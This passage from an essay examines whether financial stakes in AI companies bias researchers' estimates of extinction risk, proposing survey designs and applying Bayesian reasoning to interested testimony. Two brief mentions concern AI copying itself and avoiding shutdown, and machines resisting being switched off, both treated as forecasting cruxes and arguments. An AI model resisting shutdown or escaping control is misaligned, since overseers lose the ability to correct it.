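There are people in all four boxes of the table, so a stake in AI doesn't determine what a person thinks, but it could still have a large influence. If 40% of experts outside the companies were worried and only 20% of those inside were, it would still be easy to find famous people for every box.

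## Designing a study that could tell the explanations apart

Famous names can't tell us whether 20% or 40% of the researchers inside AI companies are worried. A survey could, if enough of them answered. Suppose that 30% of researchers inside the companies, and 40% of those outside, think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real, and only a 5% chance of announcing one that isn't. Each group must then contain about

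*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 350 people,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Telling 35% from 40% would take nearly 1,500 in each group.

Seven hundred replies isn't many, but the large surveys got very few from people at the leading laboratories. Even with enough replies, a 10-point gap would fit motivated belief and selection equally well, because people choose where to work. Four other designs could better separate the explanations.

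### The same researchers before and after a move

In a panel survey, the same people answer the same questions repeatedly, say every six months. The organisers would recruit researchers and students, ask each for their p(doom), their employer's name and the rough size of their shareholding, and wait for some of them to change jobs.

If motivated belief is right, people's estimates of existential risk should fall after they join an AI company, and fall further among those who receive more shares. If selection is right, the people who join should already have been less worried than their classmates, and their estimates should not change afterward. It would be evidence against selection at the point of entry if joiners started out as worried as everyone else, and evidence against motivated belief if nobody's estimate changed after joining or leaving.

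The organisers would test for concealment by comparing what people tell the panel in confidence with what they say in public. If someone was concealing her view, her public statements should change within weeks of her leaving the company, while her confidential answers stay the same. If the two already agreed while she worked there, she was not concealing her view.

A panel compares each person's answers before and after a move, so it needs fewer movers than an ordinary survey needs people in each group. If 12% of those who leave the industry become worried and 2% stop being worried, about 110 leavers are enough to detect the change. But if one participant in twenty leaves each year, the organisers need 2,200 participants from AI companies to find 110 leavers in a year. They also need to track the answers of people who stay, since a frightening news story could change everyone's answers.

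People often change their minds before they change jobs. Hinton's estimate of the risk rose while Google was still paying him, and a yearly panel survey might have recorded the two events in the wrong order. Redundancies would be a better test than resignations, because people who lose their jobs to cost-cutting mostly didn't choose when to leave. A student who hopes to work at a laboratory may begin to find the risk implausible two years before she applies, so the survey has to start well before people apply for jobs.

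A new job also brings new evidence, so a researcher who becomes less worried after seeing her company's safety work from the inside may have learned something. It would help to compare two engineers on the same team, one of whom owns ten times as many shares as the other, though the one with more shares probably joined earlier and may differ in other ways.

### Dates when people can sell their shares

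Sometimes a person's finances change while her job stays the same. Anthropic's shares began trading on 18 November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees had holdings reportedly worth $232 billion, or almost $44 million each on average (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*).

Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the company's filing allowed current and former staff and some other insiders to sell up to 10% of their combined locked-up holdings from the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, with more after the company reports its annual results. Investors also hold locked-up shares, so a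 survey would have to ask each employee how much she could sell and when.

Employees didn't choose these dates to suit their opinions about extinction. But they do choose whether to sell, and worried people may be quicker to sell. The organisers should therefore compare people by what they were allowed to sell, not what they sold.

Vesting and selling test different explanations. Once an employee's shares vest, she can leave and keep them, but she still benefits if the price rises. If people with a high p(doom) stay for the money, as the different-goals explanation suggests, departures should jump just after vesting. If people keep quiet for fear of losing shares, they should also speak more freely then. Motivated belief predicts little change in confidential risk estimates until people can sell, because until then their wealth still depends on the company. If those estimates stay flat even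 after people have sold nearly everything, a wish to protect the value of their shares is a poor explanation for them.

Vesting dates differ from person to person, so a study could compare new employees just before and just after their first shares vest, but it would struggle to find enough of them. Suppose a company hires 200 people a month and the survey compares two months of recruits on each side of the date, or 400 people per group. If 15% reply, as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, each group shrinks to 60, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. *Reality is often underpowered* makes the general point that even clever substitutes for randomised trials are limited by the amount of data available.

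Lock-up dates affect many more people, but all at once. If Anthropic's staff became more worried in the week of 15 December, the cause might be the shares or an alarming new model. Staff at OpenAI, which hadn't listed when Anthropic did, would provide a rough comparison. Anthropic's share price also fell from $111.50 at its opening to $88.30 two days later, cutting the paper value of everyone's holdings by a fifth. That loss may matter more to an employee than permission to sell another few percent.

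Staff may leave once they can afford to, a possibility Palazzolo raised on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* If the most worried people sell their shares, resign and stop answering surveys, the remaining staff will seem less worried on average even though nobody has changed their mind. The organisers therefore need personal email addresses so that they can still survey people who leave.

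The study's designers should also ask respondents separately how powerful AI will become and how dangerous it will be, since owning shares may affect the two beliefs differently.

### A list experiment

A researcher who gives a survey her employer, job title and age may doubt that it's really anonymous. In a list experiment, nobody learns her answer at all. The organisers divide respondents into two halves at random. One half sees four harmless statements and says how many are true, without saying which:

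- I have reviewed papers for a conference this year.
- I have worked in more than one country.
- I could program before I was twelve.
- I have never owned a car.

The other half sees the same four statements plus a fifth, "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." If the first half agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second half with 2.3, the extra 0.4 comes from the fifth statement, so about 40% of people agree with it. If only 30% of similar people agree when asked outright, about 10% are hiding their worry.

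*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) illustrates the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans about vote buying. Based on the published counts, people shown only the harmless items said that an average of 1.73 applied to them. The average was 1.93 when the list also included receiving money from a party or politician, and 1.96 when it instead included voting for someone because of the money. The differences suggest that about 20% took money and 23% were swayed by it. The second figure can't truly be higher than the first, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Direct questions gave a similar figure for taking money but a much lower one for being swayed by it, apparently because people were willing to admit the first but not the second.

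These wide margins are the method's main weakness. Only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and differences in how people answer the harmless ones obscure its effect. Blair and colleagues calculate that the method needs 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With their typical figures, telling 30% from 40% takes about 5,200 people in each group, compared with 350 for a direct question. To compare Anthropic with any other group, the organisers would need replies from almost everyone who works there, including those who do no research.

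Researchers could roughly halve the sample they need by running two list experiments on the same people, with different harmless items in each. Each half of the sample would see the sensitive statement in only one of its two lists. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes other ways to reduce the sample. One is to choose harmless items that seldom go together. For example, nearly everyone agrees with exactly one of "I work best in the morning" and "I work best at night", so the pair adds little noise. Another is to combine the list with a direct question.

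Anyone who says that all five statements are true reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) describes a way around this, proposed by Tian, that replaces the harmless statements with a number that has no fixed maximum. For example, half the sample might report how many films they saw last month. The other half would report the same number but add one if they agree with the sensitive statement, so nobody could tell from a total of six whether a respondent agreed.

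People can also miscount or lie about the total. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) finds that misreporting generally biases the usual estimate, and suggests that a sensitive item may change how people answer the other items.

Which opinions AI researchers are embarrassed to admit may also depend on where they work. An academic may fear sounding like a crackpot if she worries about extinction, while someone at Anthropic may feel awkward admitting that she doesn't. If 10% of each group hide their views in these opposite directions, the effects will cancel out in a survey that pools equal numbers of both, and the results will show no concealment.

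If the list and the direct question give similar results in each workplace, concealment can't explain much. Blair and colleagues find that the gap between the two is typically under 10 percentage points across 30 years of list experiments, so a large amount of hidden worry would be unusual. But a list experiment can't detect motivated belief. Someone who has come to believe the risk is tiny because she owns shares will sincerely leave the fifth statement out of her count.

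### Asking what people would risk

To separate goals from beliefs, a survey has to measure both. It might include this question: "Suppose you could decide for the whole world whether to launch a superintelligence. If it goes well, everyone alive gets another hundred healthy years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. What is the highest chance of disaster at which you would launch?" The question gives the respondent control over the decision because, as the earlier calculations showed, someone with almost no influence may keep working on AI however dangerous she thinks it is.

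The organisers then compare her answer with her own estimate of the risk.

| Her estimate of the risk | The most she would accept | What this suggests if she builds AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Different goals |
| 20% | 2% | She thinks someone else will build it anyway, or that her own work is harmless |
| 1% | 2% | Her low estimate explains her conduct, whether it is honest or motivated |
| 1% | 40% | She would carry on even if she thought the risk was much higher |

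A researcher in the last row fits the self-interest argument best, because her estimate plays no part in her decision. An ordinary survey would count her with the researchers who think AI is safe.

Changing the question shows what kind of goals she has. In one version, only she gets the extra years, and in another, everyone except her does. In a third, disaster means that everyone alive lives out a normal life but nobody is ever born again. Someone who would accept a high risk of this outcome, but not of being killed, may hold a person-affecting view.

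Effective altruists and members of the public should answer the same questions as the researchers. If researchers would accept about as much risk as effective altruists, the premise that the two groups have importantly different goals is false. If most of the people who build AI think the risk is greater than they would accept, different goals can't explain why they continue.

Respondents lose nothing by giving noble answers to these questions. The organisers could add a small choice with real money, such as whether to keep the $50 fee or give some of it to charity, but generosity with $50 may have little to do with how someone would run a laboratory. People may also adjust one answer to fit the other. A researcher who has just put the risk at 10% can see that accepting only 1% makes her job look bad. Asking the two questions six months apart would help with this. It wouldn't help if ten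 years in the industry had made her more tolerant of risk, because self-interest would then have changed her goals instead of her beliefs.

### Paying for accuracy about extinction

The debaters in the random-assignment experiments could win money for accurate answers, because the organisers knew the facts. This incentive doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody can collect if it happens. Suppose a survey promises that in 2100 it will pay $100 × (1 − *r*²) to everyone who now gives extinction a probability of *r*. Even someone who thinks the risk is 50% would do best to answer zero, because that earns her the full $100 if people survive, and she can't spend the money otherwise.

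One way round this is to pay the worried person first. She gets $100 today and repays a larger sum in 2050 if humanity survives. If she puts the risk at 10%, she should agree to repay about 11% more than someone who thinks there's no risk. But at 5% interest, $100 grows to about $320 in 24 years. The extra 11% raises that to about $360, which is what she would owe at 5.5% interest. People's borrowing costs differ by much more than half a percentage point, so their willingness to take such a loan reveals little about how likely they think extinction is.

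Another method, reciprocal scoring, pays forecasters for accurately predicting what a separate group of careful forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard about the question. But if self-interest has lowered everybody's estimates, they will earn the most by reproducing the error.

### What sceptical and worried forecasters disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied the disagreement more directly than anyone else. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters and rewarded persuasive arguments. Karger and colleagues reported that superforecasters in the tournament thought extinction from AI much less likely than AI experts did. For a lesser catastrophe caused by AI, the superforecasters' median estimate was 2.13% and the experts' was 12%. After four months, neither group had persuaded the other much.

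Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments for concern about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The sceptics read the case for concern and questioned experts who believed it. Pairs of opponents met by video every two weeks and summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

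| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |
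| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, so even the small convergence was partly due to the news. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

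The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which is evidence against the idea that these sceptics were simply unfamiliar with the arguments. They also differed little about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

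The organisers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Much of the remaining disagreement seemed to come from broader worldviews. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while worried participants started from what had happened to other species when humans arrived.

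The sceptics' median was less than a hundredth of the other group's. Most of them were generalists who presumably had no AI careers to protect, so people can evidently disagree this much without AI salaries. But the study didn't test motives. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the worried participants, some of whom worked on AI safety. Another strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people trust their peers to notice new evidence, though they can't rule out a wish to conform.

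By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and specialists had given it 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

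Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of existential risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple prediction of no change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends. So the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly is a sensible default that has worked badly for AI. Correcting it should bring their date of 2450 forward, but they still wouldn't know whether AI will have dangerous goals.

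A panel of AI researchers could use cruxes to test for motivated belief. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, but would raise this to 3.37% if a certain event happened by 2030 and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Researchers could commit to such updates now, and the organisers could check in 2030 whether they had made them. Suppose the researchers with the most shares lowered their estimates in full after good news but raised them by only half as much as promised after bad news, while their colleagues without shares kept both promises. Honest disagreement would be a poor explanation for that difference.

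## Deciding how far to discount an interested opinion

Nobody has run these studies on AI researchers, so anyone who hears a researcher dismiss the risk has to judge that opinion with only a rough idea of what the researcher stands to gain. People who warn about the risk also have something to gain, so any discount should apply to them too.

### What people gain by warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In an online argument about whether Mechanize's founders believed what suited them, one commenter replied that the same could be said of MIRI. It pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and the money would probably stop if they announced that extinction was very unlikely. The commenter also doubted that their experience would be worth much elsewhere.

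Others answered that Yudkowsky and Soares could earn as much elsewhere. A researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks, starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in equity. Soares was an engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize called the idea that money shapes Yudkowsky's views "very weak", even though he had just co-written an attack on their book. He added that he stood to profit far more from his own views.

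Yudkowsky wrote that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He also pointed out that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who was paying for rapid progress towards powerful AI, that making such AI safe might be a problem. He changed the mission again in the early 2020s, when he decided that safety research wouldn't be finished in time. The first change is decent evidence that he will risk losing a donor. But both changes came from his growing more worried, so they don't show how easily he could announce that he had been too worried.

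These salaries are higher than most in charity and academic work, so they give people a financial incentive to believe that AI is enormously important, whether they expect it to save humanity or destroy it. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary useful technology, about as important as the washing machine, has less to gain from either side.

Andrew Ng lists more motives for alarm in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Companies that train large models can use fear to persuade governments to burden their competitors, including those that release their models openly. Entrepreneurs can impress investors by suggesting that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings attract attention and let companies or legislators present themselves as saviours. New rules create customers for businesses that help AI companies comply.

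Ng has also seen people become alarmists gradually. They say something mild about the dangers of AI, receive praise, say something stronger, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. This is the most believable explanation on the list because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. But sceptics also get praise from other sceptics and like to be consistent. Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most. This is sensible, though slightly odd given that his whole letter is about motives.

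In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the marketing theory by collecting what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. If warning of extinction helps to sell AI, many of them should have done it, but Elon Musk was the only sitting leader who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence. Jeff Bezos thought the fear of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety rules on them.

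Lovely's evidence counts heavily against a conspiracy of the whole industry. It is weaker against the claim that particular companies have used fear as marketing, because Microsoft has nervous customers to reassure, while a start-up seeking its first billion dollars may benefit from sounding dangerous. In 2015 Sam Altman feared for humanity's existence, but by late 2023 he was saying "I think it's going to be great". That change could mean that he had never believed his warnings and no longer needed them, or that he was still worried but now had lawyers and investors to consider.

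Lovely believed that AI founders were playing down the risk of extinction as their companies grew, and cited Dario Amodei's optimistic October 2024 essay as an example. But Amodei was warning loudly again in the weeks before his company, Anthropic, sold its shares.

Scepticism can be just as useful to companies. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned that people might spread doubts about superintelligence for political ends, as tobacco companies had done about the link between smoking and cancer. The tobacco companies argued that governments shouldn't regulate yet because the science was unsettled. The same argument might work even better for superintelligence, because the science really is unsettled.

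Baum thought corporations might promote scepticism about AI risk to protect their profits, and academics to protect their funding. AI researchers had made grand predictions before and lost funding as a result. In Britain, for example, the government's research council slashed its support after a critical report in 1973. But Baum found only hints of such behaviour in 2018, and thought much of the scepticism was honest. Of 45 projects that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. AI companies have far more profit to protect now than in 2018, which makes Baum's warning more relevant but doesn't show that any particular sceptic is insincere.

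### A story that fits everyone

Self-interest can lead an executive to say AI is harmless, because he fears regulation, or that it could kill everyone, because he wants investors. If a greedy executive is equally likely to say either, neither statement is evidence that he's greedy.

An explanation based on motives is useful when it rules something out. If executives warn about extinction to raise money, they should warn most when they need money and stop when they talk to friends. If they reassure people to avoid regulation, they should be most reassuring in front of legislators. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives an example that fits the second explanation better. Altman left out extinction when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023, though few settings would have given a frightening warning more publicity.

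Someone determined to discount every opinion can always find a reason. She can ignore computer scientists who worry about AI because their careers are at stake, and farmers who worry about it because they know nothing about computers. It should bother her that nothing anyone says would then give her a reason to change her mind.

### What a dismissal is worth

The size of the discount depends on how often an expert would dismiss the risk if it were serious, and how often they would dismiss it if it weren't. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that the risk is serious. Her odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of whatever she hears.

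Suppose disinterested experts would dismiss the risk 20% of the time if it were serious and 80% of the time if it weren't. When one of them dismisses it, her new odds are

0.25 × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) = 0.0625,

which is a probability of about 6%. Now suppose that experts with a stake in AI would dismiss the risk 70% of the time if it were serious and 85% of the time if it weren't. When one of these dismisses it, her new odds are

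0.25 × (0.70 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 0.206,

or about 17%. If they would dismiss it equally often in both cases, she would stay at 20%.

Discounting the expert's opinion weakens the evidence that AI is safe, but it can't raise a reader's estimate of the risk above the 20% she started with. This is easy to miss because people often hear the reassurance before they learn about the motive. If she had trusted the expert and lowered her estimate to 6%, learning about his shares would bring it back up to 17%. She would only be taking back some reassurance that she shouldn't have accepted, though it may feel as if she has found a sign of danger.

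Her estimate could rise above 20% only if experts were *more* likely to dismiss the risk when it was serious than when it wasn't. For example, a company might hire reassuring consultants mainly when its own tests have alarmed it. If we'd hear from such consultants 90% of the time when the risk is serious and 60% of the time when it isn't, hearing from one should raise her estimate to 27%. But this accuses the company of hiding evidence, which needs more support than a financial interest, such as a leaked test result.

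The same arithmetic applies to people who warn. A warning from one of the disinterested experts would raise her estimate from 20% to 50%. If people whose careers depend on alarm would warn 85% of the time when the risk was serious and 70% of the time when it wasn't, a warning from one of them would raise her estimate only to 23%. So if a critic proved that everyone who warns about AI gains from doing so, she would have less reason to worry, but no reason to lower her estimate below the original 20%.

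All these percentages are invented. The earlier odds ratios for industry funding, 2.7 in the drug example and 88 for reviews of passive smoking, are a slightly better guide. The table multiplies the disinterested expert's odds of dismissing the risk by these ratios.

| Expert | Dismisses a serious risk | Dismisses a risk that isn't serious | Reader's estimate after a dismissal | Reader's estimate after a warning |
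|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 20% | 80% | 6% | 50% |
| Stake with the drug-sized effect | 40% | 92% | 10% | 64% |
| Stake, as in the invented example | 70% | 85% | 17% | 33% |
| Stake with the tobacco-sized effect | 96% | 99.7% | 19% | 79% |

If the drug figure suits ordinary AI researchers better, as seemed likely earlier, their dismissals should still halve the reader's estimate, from 20% to 10%. Even this may discount their opinion too much, since bias may not explain all of the drug figure. A reader who guesses the discount will probably also make it too large, because people tend to overestimate how much self-interest drives others.

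### Warnings that cost the speaker something

When someone with a stake in AI warns about it, he is usually speaking against his own interest. In two rows of the table, his warning is more convincing than one from an expert with no stake, because an expert who is strongly inclined to dismiss the risk will very rarely warn about it by mistake.

The expert in the invented example also speaks against his interest when he warns of a risk, but his warning raises the reader's estimate to only 33%. He warns 30% of the time when the risk is serious and 15% of the time when it isn't, so he is a poor judge as well as a biased one. A statement against interest therefore deserves extra weight only if the interest suppresses mistaken warnings more than sound ones. That happens if people wait until they are very sure before risking their jobs, but not if those who speak up are mostly people who enjoy defying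 their employers and would do so whether or not they were right.

A sacrifice also helps show that the speaker is sincere. Suppose there's a 50% chance that an executive is marketing, in which case he will warn whatever he thinks, and a 50% chance that he is as honest and well informed as an expert with no stake. He will then warn 90% of the time if the risk is serious and 60% of the time if it isn't, so his warning raises a reader's estimate that the risk is serious from 20% to 27%. If he gives up something that no marketer would give up, as Jacob Coxon apparently did with his Anthropic equity, she can rule out marketing and raise her estimate to 50%. A sacrifice ten times as large wouldn't raise it further, because she is already certain that he means what he says but can't tell from the sacrifice whether he's right.

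Journalists also report the few people who resign in protest and not the thousands who don't. Suppose each of a company's 5,000 employees has a 4 in 1,000 chance of resigning in protest if the risk is serious, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it isn't. If a reader picked one employee at random and found that she had resigned in protest, the likelihood ratio would be 4. But the chance that *somebody* resigns is over 99% either way, so a headline about one resignation is almost no evidence. The reader would need to know how many people had resigned, since we would expect about 20 if the risk is serious and about 5 if it isn't.

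Lawyers similarly choose expert witnesses who favour their side. Ballantyne (2015) remarks in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that a wise juror knows this and may discount the experts even if every one of them is honest. A television producer who needs one alarmed guest and one calm guest can also find both.

Selection also affects written arguments. People who believe that AI will kill everyone have a strong reason to spend years refining their case and answering objections. Most people who find the idea silly work on something else, and the few who stay to argue are often annoyed. A newcomer may then find careful essays on one side and sneering on the other, and conclude that the careful side is right. That side may be right, but she would have found much the same contrast if it were wrong.

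### Many experts with one bias

A thousand researchers can all be wrong for the same reason, such as a shared interest in the answer, without any of them lying, so their number alone doesn't settle how far to discount their opinion.

If ten disinterested experts independently dismissed the risk, the reader's estimate would fall from 20% to about one in four million. That figure is absurdly low because the calculation assumes the experts judge independently. Under the same assumption, even ten of the biased experts from the invented example would reduce her estimate to 3.5%, which is lower than a single disinterested expert could bring it.

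Suppose there's a 50% chance that the whole field shares a bias that would make everyone in it dismiss the risk regardless of the evidence, and a 50% chance that everyone judges independently and without that bias. One dismissal lowers her estimate to 14%. Ten dismissals out of ten leave it at 18%, and fifty out of fifty leave it at almost exactly 20%. More agreement makes the experts less convincing here because ten unbiased experts would all dismiss even a harmless risk only 11% of the time, so unanimity suggests that something other than the evidence is producing their answers.

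AI researchers aren't unanimous, so that example is too extreme for them. A milder version uses the correlation between people's errors, meaning how far one person's mistake predicts another's. If the errors of any two people in a group of *n* have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey are worth five independent people. The 59 people surveyed at the 2026 summit on existential risk are also worth nearly five. Nobody knows the true correlations, but if they are anywhere near this size, the much larger survey has almost no advantage over the smaller one. Asking another thousand researchers wouldn't help either.

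Money is only one possible cause of shared errors. Researchers may have learned from the same textbooks and picked up the same habit of dismissing talk of killer robots, and people who worry about AI may have read the same blog when they were young. Disagreement between people with the same stake is more informative. If two engineers joined a company in the same month, with the same number of shares, and one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 30%, their shares can't explain the difference, and it would be worth asking them what does.

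### Ezekiel Bulver and the bank balance

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true only by where it came from. Word on Fire gives the example that even if atheists generally had bad fathers, as one psychological theory holds, that would be no evidence that God exists.

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis complained that people had stopped showing that their opponents were wrong and instead explained how those opponents had become so silly. He called this Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father arguing that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody.

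One of Lewis's real examples, as FEE recounts, was the Marxist who explains people's belief in economic freedom by their social class. Anyone who says that researchers call AI safe because they own shares in AI companies is making the same kind of argument. Lewis asked, in a passage Word on Fire quotes, whether all thoughts are tainted in this way or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue. The claim that self-interest discredits every opinion would also discredit itself, and if self-interest discredits only some opinions, we need a way to tell which.

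Lewis checked the reasoning first. If a man says he has a large bank balance, you can only find out whether he's right by going through his accounts, not by studying his wishes. If his sums are wrong, his wishes may then help explain the mistake.

Pointing out a researcher's motive never refutes their argument, because anyone can examine the argument itself. The premises and steps of Stuart Russell's argument that machines will resist being switched off would be just as good or bad if a tobacco company had written them. The same is true of the sceptics' argument from gradual progress.

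Most people can't assess the arguments about AI risk themselves, and the experts who try reach very different estimates. A researcher who says only "I'd put the risk at 5%" is asking us to trust a judgment that we can't inspect, so her reliability matters a great deal. Many arguments also include testimony. If an engineer reasons that AI is controllable because her company's unpublished tests went well, we can check the reasoning, but we have to take her word for the tests.

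Yudkowsky and Soares say in *If Anyone Builds It* that executives' motives are some evidence of how far to trust the executives but not much evidence about the danger, and they beg readers to look at the arguments instead. That is good advice for readers able to follow it. On the same page, though, they cite a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist and the late Pope as people who have expressed concern. That is an appeal to testimony, and a reader who gives weight to these names may reasonably ask what each of them stands to gain and, in the Pope's case, how much he knew about machine learning.

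### When it is fair to call someone biased

Ballantyne uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what someone tells us because we think they're biased, and considers several ways to justify it. One tempting way is to assume that we're right about AI and infer that only bias can explain the mistake of an opponent who is intelligent and has read everything we have. Anyone who reasoned this way would never need to learn anything from a disagreement, because they would start by assuming they were right.

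A better argument for bias would show that the evidence is so overwhelming that only a biased person could reject it. This may work against people who think the earth is flat, since we have photographs of the earth, but we have no such direct evidence about superintelligence.

People also reason that one side must be biased and that it isn't theirs. Ballantyne compares them to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs a person's judgment but leaves her feeling clear-headed, so the pilot can't rule it out by rechecking her fuel calculations. She needs an oxygen detector. People can't feel their own bias either. Psychologists have found that people check themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts, where they find only good intentions, but check others by looking at what they do. As a result, they find far more bias in others.

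Considering the other side's arguments may not correct this. Listing the weaknesses in their own case worked well for the litigants in the bargaining experiments, but Ballantyne cites research in which people who tried harder to think of opposing reasons often became more confident in their first opinion. Perhaps they struggled to think of reasons and took this as a sign that there were few.

The most defensible kind of debunking points to a specific cause. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is correct, because you already knew how fathers tend to judge their sons. But if he judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour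 his own students, he deserves more credit. Ballantyne argues that we have to look for such facts about our opponents, and that we seldom do.

In AI, the job that biases someone often also informs them. An engineer at a leading laboratory owns shares in it, but she has also seen models that outsiders haven't. A safety researcher whose funding depends on worried donors has also spent ten years on the arguments. If we ignored everyone with a stake, we'd be left mainly with people who know little about the subject. So an expert's stake is a reason to give their opinion less weight, but seldom to ignore it.

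People can apply the same test to their own beliefs. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose, more or less on a whim, to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while Harvard students tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. He was disturbed to think that his own opinion might have depended on where he chose to study.

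For such cases, Vavova (2016) proposes in *Irrelevant Influences* that you should revise your confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you're mistaken. "Independent" means that you set aside the belief in question and your arguments for it. Vavova imagines an experiment in which people read data and become convinced that pets help elderly patients. The experimenters then reveal that they used hidden images to push half the participants towards this conclusion. A participant can't use her belief that pets help as evidence that she was in the other half, because that belief is the one in question. She has a 50% chance of having been pushed, so she should become less confident.

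Vavova thinks the possibility of bias should change what people believe only when there is some reason to think the bias is likely. The mere possibility is always there, and nobody could meet a requirement to prove that they are unbiased before believing anything.

Suppose a researcher notices that her friends who joined one laboratory came to fear AI, while equally able friends who joined another came to find the fear ridiculous. She can't keep her confidence by saying that she was lucky to join the right laboratory if her only reason for thinking so is what she learned there. She could keep more of it if she had a separate reason, such as her laboratory showing its staff far more test results. She would have reason to be less confident if her laboratory had an unusually charismatic chief executive. Vavova gives a similar example, in which philosophy students may adopt their opinions from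 a charismatic teacher, so those with a dull teacher have less to worry about.

Ballantyne's and Vavova's arguments together imply that we can fairly discount a researcher's testimony because of her motives when four conditions hold: we are relying on her judgment and can't check her reasons, we have evidence from outside the dispute that this kind of interest distorts this kind of judgment, we have looked for anything that might offset the distortion, and we are ready to discount people on our own side by the same amount. The evidence from debaters, litigants and drug trials meets the second condition, but it supports only a moderate discount.

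Many cases will remain unclear. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is reason enough to worry about the belief but not to give it up. Yarandi argues that the worry can still be a practical reason to do something about it. For example, a reader who learns that a reassuring expert owns $40 million of AI shares might look for a critic who owns none. Someone who has just finished a frightening book might look for the best reply to it.
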